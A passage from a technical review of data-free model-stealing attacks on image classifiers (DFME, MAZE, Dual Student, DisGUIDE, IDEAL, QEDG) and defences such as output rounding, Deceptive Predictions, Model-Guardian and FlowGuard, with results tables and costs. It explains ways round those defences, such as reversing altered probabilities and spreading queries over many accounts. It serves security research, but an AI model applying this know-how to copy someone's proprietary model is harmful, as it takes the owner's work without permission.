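The KL divergence and the ℓ1 distance behave differently when the two models nearly agree. Suppose the victim gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and the substitute gives it 0.80. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the substitute's logit for "dog" has a size equal to the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.10. Once the substitute reaches 0.89, the size is only 0.01. The corresponding gradient of the ℓ1 distance has a size of 1 in both cases, because the slope of the absolute value is equally steep however small the gap is.

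Fang and colleagues had already noticed this in white-box distillation. With the KL divergence or the squared error, the gradients faded as the student learned the current images, and the generator stopped improving. They used the ℓ1 distance for this reason. Truong and colleagues extend the argument to the input gradient. For the ℓ1 distance, it is

Σ sign(vᵢ − sᵢ) × (∂vᵢ/∂x − ∂sᵢ/∂x)

When the models nearly agree, the gradient of the KL divergence contains the relative difference between their probabilities instead of the sign, and this difference approaches zero. The gradient also passes through the step that converts logits to probabilities, which Truong and colleagues prove can shrink a gradient but never enlarge it.

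The ℓ1 gradient tends to shrink too, because the expression in brackets is the difference between the two models' slopes, which gets smaller as the substitute improves. Truong and colleagues say they cannot prove their claim rigorously without further assumptions, but in their measurements the ℓ1 gradient shrank more slowly and by less.

DFME performed much better with the ℓ1 distance than with the KL divergence. With the same query budget, switching from the KL divergence to the ℓ1 distance raised its accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN. However, MAZE's published results are also high, even though it uses the KL divergence. MAZE differs from DFME in several other ways, including its ten directions and its experience replay, so other design choices may be able to compensate for the KL divergence.

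### Recovering the logits

Prediction services usually return probabilities, not logits, so the attacker has to work backwards. A network converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

Vᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

The logarithm of a probability is the logit plus a constant. The attacker doesn't know this constant, which is the same for every class but differs from image to image. Truong and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average log-probability over all classes.

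Suppose the victim returns probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for wolf and 0.02 for cat. Their natural logarithms are −0.11, −2.53 and −3.91, which average −2.18. Subtracting the average gives 2.08, −0.34 and −1.73. These are the true logits if the true logits average zero, and otherwise they are all off by the same amount.

The method therefore depends on the average being close to zero, which softmax does not guarantee. Truong and colleagues checked three victims with different architectures and found averages of about 0.00002 or less, while the logits were on the order of 1. The recovered logits were therefore almost exact. Without the correction, the errors averaged between 3.9 and 5.0, and DFME's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.2% on CIFAR-10 but only from 95.2% to 94.4% on SVHN.

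Recovering logits this way requires a positive probability for every class, so it fails if the service returns only a label or rounds small probabilities to zero.

### How well did the attacks work?

The table gives the main published results for both attacks, from 2020 and 2021. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes.

| Attack | Dataset | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Share of victim's accuracy | Queries |
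|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | FashionMNIST | 91.04% | 81.9% | 90% | 5 million |
| MAZE | SVHN | 95.25% | 93.85% | 99% | 5 million |
| MAZE | GTSRB | 97.43% | 88.31% | 91% | 30 million |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 89.85% | 97% | 30 million |
| DFME | SVHN | 96.2% | 95.2% | 99% | 2 million |
| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 92% | 20 million |

With 30 million queries, DFME reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as MAZE with the same number of queries. However, the victims were different networks, so the scores do not show which attack is better.

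The SVHN results are less impressive than they look, because Truong and colleagues' substitute reached 84.1% accuracy even when they queried the victim with only random noise. On CIFAR-10, where noise was useless, nearly all of the substitute's accuracy came from the generator.

Kariyappa and colleagues found that MAZE did better on three of four datasets than Knockoff Nets, which sends the victim public images. On CIFAR-10, MAZE reached 89.85% accuracy, while Knockoff Nets reached 82.56% with CIFAR-100 images. But Knockoff Nets used only the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, and MAZE made 600 times as many queries. Truong and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 images against a CIFAR-10 victim and reached 93.5%, which is better than their own data-free attack. The two public-image results use the same pair of datasets, so the strength of this baseline depends heavily on how the researchers trained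 it.

### Problems with reproducing the results

Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE but reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10, about half the published 89.85%. They worked from the paper's description because Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code at the time. The later version of the MAZE paper links to public code.

Truong and colleagues attacked a larger and more accurate victim than Kariyappa and colleagues did, and they used 20 million queries instead of 30 million. The smaller budget would have lowered the score somewhat, since Kariyappa and colleagues list 30 million queries as necessary to reach even 90% of their CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 44 points. On SVHN, the reproduction reached 91.1%, fairly close to the published 93.85%, so it failed only on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Missing details or unsuitable settings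 could plausibly explain the failure, but the comparison doesn't show which attack, if either, is at fault.

DFME has also been hard to reproduce exactly. Miura and colleagues built on its published code and used the same budget of 20 million queries, but their substitutes reached 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 88.1%. In a few runs, the substitute did not learn at all. They restarted any run still below 40% after 10 million queries, so the 80.6% leaves out the worst failures.

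Such failures would be a bigger problem for a real attacker than for a researcher. The reported query budgets leave out abandoned runs, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that theirs also leave out the queries used to find good settings. The attack seems to be sensitive to these settings. Without a test set, an attacker might not notice that a run was failing.

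## What if the victim returns only a label, or altered probabilities?

Forward differences relies on small changes in the victim's probabilities, which a hard label hides. Suppose changing the input by 0.001 lowers the victim's probability for "dog" from 0.6200 to 0.6198. An attacker who sees both probabilities can calculate a slope of −0.2, but one who sees only the most likely class gets "dog" twice, so the slope appears to be zero.

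The nudge changes the label only when the image is almost exactly on a decision boundary, so almost every measured slope is zero. When the label does change, the measured slope is thousands of times too large. For example, if the victim has two classes and the nudge lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.5001 to 0.4999, an attacker who counts "dog" as 1 and the other class as 0 measures a slope of −1,000, although the true slope is still −0.2.

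The nudge still changes the substitute's output, so the estimated gradient of the disagreement is not zero. But it contains only the substitute's term, which the attacker could compute by backpropagation without sending any queries. The attacker can still train the generator to make images that the substitute labels differently from the victim's last answer, but cannot tell how close the victim is to changing that answer.

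Researchers disagree about how common label-only services are. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, state that most prediction services reveal only the top label, whereas Truong and colleagues state that most return probabilities. The 2016 comparison by Tramèr and colleagues supports the claim that most return probabilities. However, an owner can always switch to returning only labels, and *MisGUIDE* (2024), a paper on defences, calls this a standard precaution.

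### DFME with hard labels

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) tested DFME with hard labels. DFME's ℓ1 loss needs logits, which labels don't provide, so the paper used a multi-margin loss instead. This loss penalises the substitute unless its score for the victim's label beats every other score by a set margin. The choice helped DFME, which reached 68.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.35% using cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on labels.

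| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | DFME with probabilities | DFME with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 99.15% | 97.85% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 95.33% | 93.87% |
| GTSRB | 97.21% | 96.35% | 85.69% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.84% | 85.17% | 48.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.10% | 68.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99% | 26.46% | 6.91% |

The budget was 20 million queries for the two CIFAR datasets and 2 million for the others. With hard labels instead of probabilities, DFME's accuracy fell by less than two points on each of the digit datasets. The generator probably needs little guidance there, since even random noise works fairly well on SVHN. Accuracy fell by 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 36 on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-100, the attack was already weak with probabilities and almost failed with hard labels.

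The missing gradient explains only part of the lost accuracy, because a hard label also gives the substitute less information about each image. Beetham and colleagues' own attack, which uses a second substitute instead of estimating the victim's gradient, also lost 13 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 on FashionMNIST. On this rough comparison, less informative labels could explain more than half of DFME's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less than a third on FashionMNIST.

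### Searching for the boundary

A label does contain useful information at a decision boundary, where about half of all small nudges change it. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, built an attack on this fact, called ZSDB3KD. It has no generator and changes the images directly:

1. Start with noise images and ask the victim to label them.
2. Take an image from one class and an image from another, and repeatedly halve the line between them to find the point where the label changes.
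3. Send the victim 200 randomly nudged copies of that boundary point. Give each nudge a sign of +1 if the copy falls on the far side of the boundary and −1 if it stays on the near side.
4. Average the signed nudges. The result points roughly straight across the boundary.
5. Use this direction to find the nearest point on the boundary, then move the image away from it, and repeat.

In symbols, the estimated direction is

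(1/Q) Σ sign_q · u_q

where u_q is a random nudge and Q is the number of nudges. The formula resembles forward differences, except that a sign replaces the measured slope.

A classifier learns to separate its training images clearly, so they should lie farther from its boundaries than noise does. Moving an image away from the boundary should therefore make it more like a training image. Wang then builds a soft label for each finished image from its distances to the boundaries with the other classes, giving closer classes more probability. On CIFAR-10, pictures of dogs were closer to the boundary with "cat" than to the one with "truck".

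The substitute reached 59.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.30% for the victim and 13.53% for a substitute trained on random noise. Without the extra images made by flipping, rotating and cropping the finished ones, its accuracy was 37.58%.

Wang gives no total, but Sanyal and colleagues estimate that the attack also needs about 4 billion queries, or 50,000 for each of the 80,000 images that Wang made. That is 200 times DFME's budget for CIFAR-10, and it would cost $3.2 million at $0.0008 a query. Stealing from hard labels doesn't always take this many queries. Sanyal and colleagues' own attack, which learns from computer-drawn shapes and doesn't estimate the victim's gradient, used 8 million to reach 67.03% against a similar victim.

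Wang's other experiments suggest that the images were a bigger problem than the labels. The same substitute network reached 77.28% when trained on real CIFAR-10 images and their correct labels, without using the victim's outputs. Adding the victim's probabilities raised this only slightly, to 77.81%, and adding soft labels built from boundary distances raised it to 78.30%.

### Rounding and noise

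An owner who wants to keep returning probabilities can make them less precise. Forward differences divides the change in the loss by ε, so any error in that change grows by a factor of 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, an error of 0.001 in the loss becomes

0.001 / 0.001 = 1

in the slope. Rounding to three decimal places can shift each probability by up to 0.0005, so the measured change between two answers can easily be off by 0.001.

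Whether an error of 1 matters depends on the size of the true slope. Along a random direction, the slope is typically the length of the gradient divided by √d, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a gradient of length 1, a typical slope is about 0.018, so an error of 1 is about 55 times as large as the slope.

Rounding and random noise do different damage. Rounding hides the effect of most nudges. In the example above, a single probability would change by about 0.000018 per nudge, so about one nudge in 55 would push it over a rounding threshold and show a jump of 0.001. That jump would have the right sign, but the queries for the other 54 nudges would be wasted. Random noise makes every nudge appear to cause a large change, but the sign of that change is right only slightly more than half the time. Noise on this scale could be very damaging, since DFME failed on CIFAR-10 when Truong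 and colleagues reversed its estimates at random.

DFME is especially sensitive to rounding because it uses the logarithms of the victim's probabilities. If a class's probability rises from just below 0.0015 to just above it, a service that rounds to three decimal places reports 0.001 and then 0.002. With ten classes, the recovered logit jumps by about 0.6, so DFME estimates a slope of about 600 over an input step of 0.001.

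Rounding alone is a weak defence because the attacker can use a larger nudge. A nudge of 0.1 would reduce the error in the slope from 1 to 0.01, although larger nudges make the slope less accurate wherever the victim's output curves. Sending the same query many times averages out fresh noise, but in the example it would take about 3,000 repeats to bring the error down to the size of the slope. Noise that stays fixed for each image is harder to get around, because repeating the query returns the same answer.

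The image format can cause a similar problem. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels for each colour, spaced 0.0078 apart on a scale from −1 to 1. A nudge of length 0.001 changes each of the 3,072 values by only about 0.00002. If a service accepts only such files, saving the nudged image would undo the change in all but a few values and shift those by a whole level. The attacker would again need a larger nudge.

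### Altering the probabilities on purpose

Some defences change the probabilities much more than rounding does, to spoil the substitute's training data. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them against DFME on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 20 million queries.

| Defence | What it does | Victim's accuracy | DFME substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Returns true probabilities | 95.54% | 88.10% |
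| Diverse ensemble | Adds randomness by using several differing models | 95.06% | 83.70% |
| Adaptive misinformation | Misleads users whose inputs look unlike the training data | 94.62% | 82.02% |
| Prediction poisoning | Misdirects the substitute's training | 95.16% | 70.53% |
| Reverse sigmoid | Adds noise to the probabilities | 91.81% | 67.84% |
| Deceptive Predictions | Flattens the probabilities but keeps their order | 95.54% | 53.53% |

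Reverse sigmoid gave honest users nearly four more wrong answers per hundred images. Deceptive Predictions, Yang and colleagues' own method, never changes the top label. It adds the same number r to every probability, then divides each result by the new total. With r = 0.5, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for dog, wolf and cat become 0.56, 0.23 and 0.21.

This can affect honest users who rely on the probabilities themselves, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does not, because honest users need only the order of the classes. For example, someone might accept the classifier's answer when its probability is above 0.8 and ask a person to check the rest. With ten classes and r = 0.5, no probability can exceed 0.25, so a person would have to check every image.

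The change is also easy to reverse. With ten classes, no probability can fall below 0.083, and an attacker who notices this floor can work out r. The attacker can then recover each original probability by multiplying the altered one by 6 and subtracting 0.5.

More generally, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and keep only the top label. In the table, Deceptive Predictions reduced DFME's accuracy to 53.53%. Beetham and colleagues got 68.40% from DFME with hard labels, using the same network types and budget and a victim of almost the same accuracy. An attacker facing Deceptive Predictions would therefore do better to discard the probabilities. Sanyal and colleagues point out that defences which preserve the top label fail against attacks that need only that label.

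To stop such attacks by altering its output, the owner would have to give some wrong labels, and honest users would receive them too. Even this may only slow the attacker down. Sanyal and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Chandrasekaran and colleagues for a service that returns a wrong label with probability ρ, where ρ is less than one half. An attack that would otherwise take q queries can still succeed with

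8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries, where δ sets the permitted chance of failure. If 10% of labels are wrong, the first factor is 12.5, and if 40% are wrong, it is 200. Real attacks on image classifiers may need far more or fewer queries than the formula gives, but it suggests that wrong labels would make a service useless to its customers before they made stealing impossible.

### Detecting synthetic queries

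An owner can also look for suspicious inputs. Model-Guardian combines Deceptive Predictions with a detector for generated images. Generators make pictures by repeatedly enlarging small arrays of numbers, which leaves traces that real photographs lack.

The detector passes each query through a separate network that the owner holds, and computes how that network's output changes with each pixel. The resulting input gradient retains little of the picture's content, which makes the traces easier to find. Three classifiers then examine the gradient. Yang and colleagues trained one on images from DFME's generator, one on images from another generator, ProGAN, and one on images from a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. If any classifier labels the query synthetic, the service returns deceptive probabilities. After 50,000 queries from a user, the service cuts off that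 user if it has flagged more than half of them.

On CIFAR-10, this defence held the substitutes from seven attacks to between 10.6% and 14.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The cut-off accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. DFME reached only 15.22% against the detector alone, but 53.53% against deceptive probabilities alone. A limit of 50,000 queries leaves DFME about 28 iterations instead of roughly 11,000.

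The detector caught 94.9% of individual attack images on average and wrongly flagged 4.1% of real ones. When Yang and colleagues trained it on the images instead of the gradients, it caught only 72.5%. An honest user who uploads ordinary photographs is very unlikely to reach the 50% limit, but one who uploads many AI-generated pictures could easily reach it, because the detector is designed to catch those too.

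Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot resist an attacker with many accounts. Spreading twenty million queries over just over 400 accounts would keep each account below 50,000. The attacker would still receive deceptive probabilities, but the top labels would be correct.

*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it checks each query separately and can block it before the victim answers. It is designed for intrusion detection systems in energy networks, which often return only "attack" or "benign", leaving no probabilities to alter.

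FlowGuard uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping between real data and random noise. The flow gives each input a log-likelihood, a score for how typical it is of the legitimate data. The service blocks inputs that score below a threshold. In an example with ten CIFAR-10 queries and a threshold of 5,000, five real images scored between 8,479 and 16,886, and five images from MAZE scored between −1,504 and −1,349.

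In the main test, with 200 attack images and 200 real ones, FlowGuard caught 96.5% of MAZE's queries and all of those from DisGUIDE, an attack that trains two substitutes. Spreading the queries over 100 accounts did not change FlowGuard's results. It did reduce detection of MAZE from 84% to zero for PRADA, an older detector that measures the distances between one user's queries.

However, FlowGuard also blocked 17% of the real images, which most paying customers would not tolerate. If one query in a hundred came from an attacker, about 95% of the blocked queries would come from honest customers. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested just one dataset and one victim, with one run per condition, and used photographs instead of network traffic. They did not test an attacker who trains the generator to produce images that the flow model scores as typical.

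Results for the same detector can vary greatly between papers. FDINet, which looks for distortions in the victim's internal activations, caught 98% of MAZE's queries with 2% false alarms when Yang and colleagues tested them in groups of 500. When Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on individual queries, it caught 54.5% with 53% false alarms, which is no better than chance. The victims and testing methods differed, so neither result reliably predicts how FDINet would perform on a real service.

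### Which defences act on the gradient estimate?

Rounding and slight noise mainly harm gradient estimation. Rounding 0.9003 to 0.900 barely affects what a substitute learns, but it can hide the change in the victim's output between two nearly identical images, which the attacker needs to estimate a gradient. An attack that trains its generator without comparing such pairs would be affected very little.

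Hard labels prevent the comparison and also give the substitute less to learn from. Oliynyk and colleagues' results with real CIFAR-10 images show that the second effect is small for an attacker with suitable images. Deceptive Predictions targets anyone who trains on the probabilities, including attackers with real photographs. With ten classes and r = 0.5, it makes the victim's slopes six times smaller but does not reverse them.

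Model-Guardian's detector and FlowGuard act on synthetic inputs whether or not the attacker estimates a gradient. Model-Guardian held DisGUIDE to 14.93% and DFME to 11.81%, although only DFME uses forward differences. Neither defense is designed to stop an attacker who sends real photographs.

A detector could in principle target forward differences, because every nudged image is almost a copy of another query. In Yang and colleagues' test, SEAT, a defence that looks for pairs of similar queries, flagged 76% of DFME's queries in groups of 500. But it also flagged 81% of DisGUIDE's, which include no nudged copies. SEAT may have been detecting a general similarity among a generator's images. If so, an attacker who stopped using forward differences would be no harder to detect.

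## Can the attacker's own models supply the missing gradient?

An attacker can avoid estimating the victim's gradient by computing the generator's loss with only models the attacker owns. Backpropagation then gives the exact gradient of that loss. The victim still labels the images that train the substitute.

An untrained substitute gives the generator almost no guidance, so an objection that Fang and colleagues raised in 2019 applies here. They were writing about distillation, where the teacher's gradient is available. Truong and colleagues took up the objection for model stealing and suggested that very rough estimates of the victim's gradient are enough early on, because the substitute soon provides a stronger signal. They also suggested that an attacker could first train a poor substitute on public images and then improve it with a generator.

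The crudest way to leave the victim out of the gradient is to keep the usual disagreement loss and treat the victim's answer as a constant. This shortcut failed in the two-pixel example. *MEGA* (Hong, Huang and Chen, 2022) reports that an attack called DaST works this way, and tests it with hard labels against small classifiers that were more than 99% accurate on MNIST and 91% on FashionMNIST. The substitutes reached 68.69% and 33.07%, and their accuracy fluctuated throughout training.

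### Two substitutes instead of one

Dual Student, the 2023 attack by Beetham and colleagues, puts a second substitute in the victim's place. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of images, run them through both substitutes and measure the ℓ1 distance between the outputs.
2. Backpropagate through both substitutes and the generator, and update the generator once to increase that distance.
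3. Generate new images, send each to the victim once, and train both substitutes to match the answers. Do this five times.

The two substitutes start with different random weights. They learn to agree on the kinds of image that the victim has labelled, but are more likely to differ on other kinds, where they have no labels to learn from. If they give different answers for an image, at least one of them must differ from the victim's answer.

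The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a single score,

S₁ − S₂ = (S₁ − V) + (V − S₂)

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|S₁ − S₂| ≤ |S₁ − V| + |S₂ − V|

The attacker can compute and differentiate the left side without the victim. The right side is the total error of the two substitutes. If the two differ by 0.6, their errors add up to at least 0.6, so at least one is off by 0.3 or more.

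However, a small disagreement does not guarantee small errors. Suppose V = 1 and S₁ = S₂ = 0 for some image. Both substitutes are wrong and their errors total 2, but their disagreement is zero. The generator's loss therefore does not reward making more images like this one, although they would be among the most useful to query.

Beetham and colleagues also overstate the effect of increasing the disagreement when they write that it ensures that one of the substitutes moves farther from the victim. In the two-pixel example, V = 3a + b and the first substitute was a + b. Let the second substitute be either 2a + b or a + 2b. At the point (1, 1), both give a score of 3, so the disagreement is 1, the first substitute's error is 2 and the second's is 1. The table shows the effect of a step of 0.5 times the gradient of the disagreement.

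| Second substitute | Gradient of the disagreement | Disagreement after the step | First substitute's error | Second substitute's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| a + 2b | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the second substitute is 2a + b, it has learned part of the victim's extra dependence on a. The gradient then points the same way as the true one, (2, 0), and following it increases both substitutes' errors. If the second substitute is a + 2b instead, the gradient is at right angles to the true one. Following it increases the disagreement just as much, but the total error falls from 3 to 2.5 and neither substitute's error grows. The method therefore depends on the substitutes having already learned something about the victim, which is a version of Fang and colleagues' objection.

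### How close is the replacement gradient?

Beetham and colleagues compared their gradient with the one an attacker would get from white-box access. They scaled both to length 1 and measured the distance between them. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, this distance is

√(2 − 2 cos θ)

The distance between two gradients scaled to unit length is 0 when they point the same way and about 1.414 when they are at right angles. Dual Student's gradient was closer to the white-box gradient than DFME's forward-difference estimate on both generated images and real CIFAR-10 photographs, whether the victim returned probabilities or hard labels.

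DFME's estimate is easy to beat by this measure. It uses one random direction, which gives a typical cosine of 0.018 and so a distance of about 1.401. Any gradient even slightly aligned with the victim's would do better. The distance also doesn't account for the fact that errors in forward differences are random and partly cancel over many images. If both substitutes differ from the victim in the same way, their gradient has the same error on every affected image, and averaging does not help.

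Adversarial examples give better evidence that substitutes can learn the victim's gradients. Beetham and colleagues altered real CIFAR-10 images in small steps along a substitute's input gradient, changing each colour value by at most 3 out of 255, and then ran the victim on them. Images made with a Dual Student substitute, trained on probabilities, fooled the victim 91.04% of the time. The rate was 96.78% with the victim's own gradient, 83.59% with a DFME substitute, and only 55.01% with a separate model trained on the victim's real training data.

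By the end of the attack, then, a substitute's input gradients near real photographs are a good replacement for the victim's. Training the generator requires more accurate gradients, because it depends on the small difference between two of them, and modest errors in each can be larger than that difference.

### What the second substitute saves

Dual Student doesn't query the victim when it updates the generator, so with the same settings as DFME, each iteration takes 5 queries per image instead of 7, or 1,280 instead of 1,792 for a batch of 256. If this saving were its only advantage, Dual Student would need 5/7 as many queries as DFME to reach any given accuracy. Beetham and colleagues read the actual query counts off their training curves for CIFAR-10 with a victim that returns probabilities.

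| Substitute's accuracy | DFME's queries | 5/7 of DFME's queries | Dual Student's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.89 million | 3.49 million | 3.57 million |
| 80% | 7.02 million | 5.01 million | 5.54 million |
| 85% | 11.56 million | 8.26 million | 6.43 million |

Up to 80% accuracy, Dual Student saved slightly fewer queries than skipping gradient estimation alone would explain, so its generator was probably no better than DFME's. Between 80% and 85%, the savings were much larger. This pattern fits the view that substitute models guide the generator poorly early in training and well later on. It also suggests that Fang and colleagues overstated the problem, since Dual Student completed the early stage without any gradient from the victim and still used fewer queries than DFME.

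The next table gives final accuracies for budgets of 20 million queries on the CIFAR datasets and 2 million on the others. The gains are in percentage points over DFME with the same kind of output.

| Dataset | Dual Student with probabilities | Gain over DFME | Dual Student with hard labels | Gain over DFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36% | 0.2 | 99.25% | 1.4 |
| SVHN | 95.72% | 0.4 | 95.43% | 1.6 |
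| GTSRB | 96.40% | 0.1 | 93.20% | 7.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.17% | 6.0 | 80.53% | 31.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.34% | 3.2 | 78.72% | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.32% | 18.9 | 9.77% | 2.9 |

The gains are mostly larger with hard labels, which hide the small changes that forward differences rely on. But some of the improvement may be unrelated to gradients. Beetham and colleagues average the outputs of their two substitutes, which usually raises accuracy a little, while DFME has only one.

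CIFAR-100 is the exception. With hard labels, Dual Student reached only 9.77% accuracy, against the victim's 77.99%. Beetham and colleagues point to class imbalance in the generated images. They found that the generator produced some classes much more often than others, and nothing in the loss makes it cover all 100.

The attack's accuracy also depends on the number of substitute updates per generator update. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 91% with four to six, but fell to 66.59% with one and 76.05% with ten.

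### DisGUIDE

Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, also train two substitutes on the same images and reward the generator for making them disagree. They measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the two probabilities for each class. Their attack differs from Dual Student mainly in what surrounds this loss:

- A class-diversity term rewards the generator when the substitutes' average prediction over a batch is spread evenly across the classes. Sanyal and colleagues had used the same term to balance classes.
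- Experience replay, which MAZE also uses, stores up to a million labelled images and adds three stored batches to each new one.
- The attack turns one generated image in eight grey, because this had helped Sanyal and colleagues to get a better mix of classes.

DisGUIDE updates the generator once for every new batch it sends to the victim. Dual Student did badly at that ratio, but replay gives DisGUIDE's substitutes four updates for each generator update, which is within the range that worked for Dual Student. DisGUIDE probably gets much the same balance between substitute and generator training with a fifth of the queries.

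DisGUIDE reached 94.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with probabilities and 20 million queries, compared with 95.54% for the victim. It needed an average of 3.13 million queries to match the 88.10% that DFME reached with 20 million. It reached 93.36% from probabilities and 87.93% from hard labels with 8 million queries. Neither version estimates a gradient from the victim, so the gap of about five points is roughly the accuracy lost by using the less informative labels.

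The CIFAR-100 results are the most useful for judging how much the missing gradient matters. With 10 million queries, DisGUIDE reached 69.47% accuracy from probabilities and 58.72% from hard labels. Dual Student, with the same types of network and twice the queries, had reached 45.32% and 9.77%. Neither attack uses the victim's gradient, so its absence cannot explain the difference. Better class balance, replay or tuning must account for it. Rosenthal and colleagues do not report a DisGUIDE run without the diversity term, so how much that term contributed to the difference is unknown.

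Like Dual Student, DisGUIDE gives its generator the same signal when the two substitutes agree, whether they are right or wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes could agree completely on wrong answers, although this did not happen in their experiments, and they suggest starting again if it does. But an attacker may not be able to tell that it has happened without querying the victim on images from some other source.

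Choosing when to stop is also difficult, because accuracy can fluctuate during the attack. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and saw accuracy swing from 51.43% after 7.4 million queries to 74.10% after 8.8 million. They think this may be because every generator update changes the kind of images the substitutes train on. Their own attack, MetaDFME, trains a temporary copy of the generator for a few steps, uses the copy's images, and then moves the permanent generator only part of the way towards the copy. It was steadier than DisGUIDE and improved accuracy by up to 10.3%. *CaBaGe* instead divides each batch among several generators, so that if one makes too many images of a class, the others can make fewer.

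### Generators that cooperate with the substitute

Other attacks use only one substitute and train the generator to make images that it classifies confidently, instead of images on which substitutes disagree. Hong and colleagues reason that a well-trained victim is usually confident about real images, so useful queries should also get confident answers. Training the generator to increase the victim's confidence would require the victim's gradient, so their attack, MEGA, increases the substitute's confidence instead. With hard labels, MEGA reached 89.43% on MNIST with about 340,000 queries and 52.04% on FashionMNIST with about 480,000.

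Images that the substitute classifies with high confidence are useful queries when the substitute is wrong. If it confidently classifies an image as a dog and the victim labels it "frog", training on the victim's label corrects a serious error. A poor substitute makes many such errors, so the method can work from the start.

Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, developed this into an attack for small budgets. In each round, the attacker:

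1. starts a new generator with random weights;
2. picks a class at random for each image, and trains the generator for five steps so that the substitute assigns the images to those classes, with a second term that keeps the classes balanced;
3. sends each finished image to the victim once and trains the substitute on the label.

The five-step limit is meant to stop the generator from fitting the substitute's peculiarities. With 250,000 queries and only hard labels, the substitute reached 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.85% for the victim. Accuracy fell to 62.68% without the balancing term, to 55.32% when the attack reused the same generator every round, and to 10.68%, about chance, without the confidence term.

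These results are surprising compared with the DeepInversion experiments, where images optimised only for a chosen class produced a student with 13.61% accuracy, even though the optimisation used the teacher's exact gradients. IDEAL used gradients from an imperfect substitute. The experiments differ in many ways, including IDEAL's use of a generator, but they suggest that a class-based objective works much better when the images keep changing with the substitute, even if the gradient comes from a less accurate model.

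Backpropagating through a substitute also avoids the problem that forward differences have with larger images, but large tasks remain hard. Zhang and colleagues tested IDEAL on twelve ImageNet classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and its substitute reached 57.95% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.53%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached only 27.95%, compared with 64.53%, even with 2 million queries.

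*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) also uses the substitute to guide its generator, because the victim returns only hard labels. It stores the generated images and modifies them before querying the victim.

### Fewer queries with hard labels

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that cooperative generators waste queries. As the substitute improves, its predictions on images it classifies easily increasingly match the victim's, so it learns little from querying them. Their attack, QEDG, keeps the class-based loss and adds two terms. One rewards images to which the substitute gives similar probabilities for every class, which places them near its decision boundaries. The other rewards differences between images of the same class, which spreads them along those boundaries.

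QEDG also gets more training data from each query. When the victim and the substitute agree on an image, the attacker flips or rotates it and keeps the same label without querying the victim again. Pei and colleagues found that the victim usually gives the altered image the same label, presumably because images on which the models agree tend to be farther from the decision boundary.

The attack reached 80.24% on MNIST with 5,000 queries, 43.86% on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 and 22.32% on CIFAR-100 with 200,000. When Pei and colleagues ran IDEAL themselves, it reached 33.88% on CIFAR-10 with 50,000. That result may understate IDEAL, because they got 58.82% from it on MNIST with 20,000 queries, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 96.32% with 25,000, using a different type of network.

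Pei and colleagues also tested the parts of QEDG separately on CIFAR-10.

| Added to the class-based loss | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images near the boundary | 23.1% |
| Flips and rotations | 31.9% |
| Varied images | 40.8% |
| Varied images + images near the boundary | 38.8% |
| Varied images + flips and rotations | 41.9% |
| All three | 43.8% |

Variety accounts for most of the result. Moving images towards the boundary is central to the argument for the method, and it lowered accuracy by two points when added to variety alone. It raised accuracy by about two points when the flips and rotations were also present. Pei and colleagues explain that the boundary term by itself gathers the images around the point where all the classes meet. The substitute's predictions are uncertain for images there, but many of those images are nearly interchangeable.

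### What the attacker still needs from the victim

These attacks send each image to the victim once and need only a hard label in return, so they work without probabilities or pairs of nearly identical queries. The attacker still needs a great many labels to get an accurate copy, as the CIFAR-10 results show. The costs use the Amazon prices quoted earlier, with the lower rate for every query after the first million.

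| Attack, with hard labels only | Queries | Cost | Substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Student | 20 million | $16,200 | 78.72% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | $6,600 | 87.93% |
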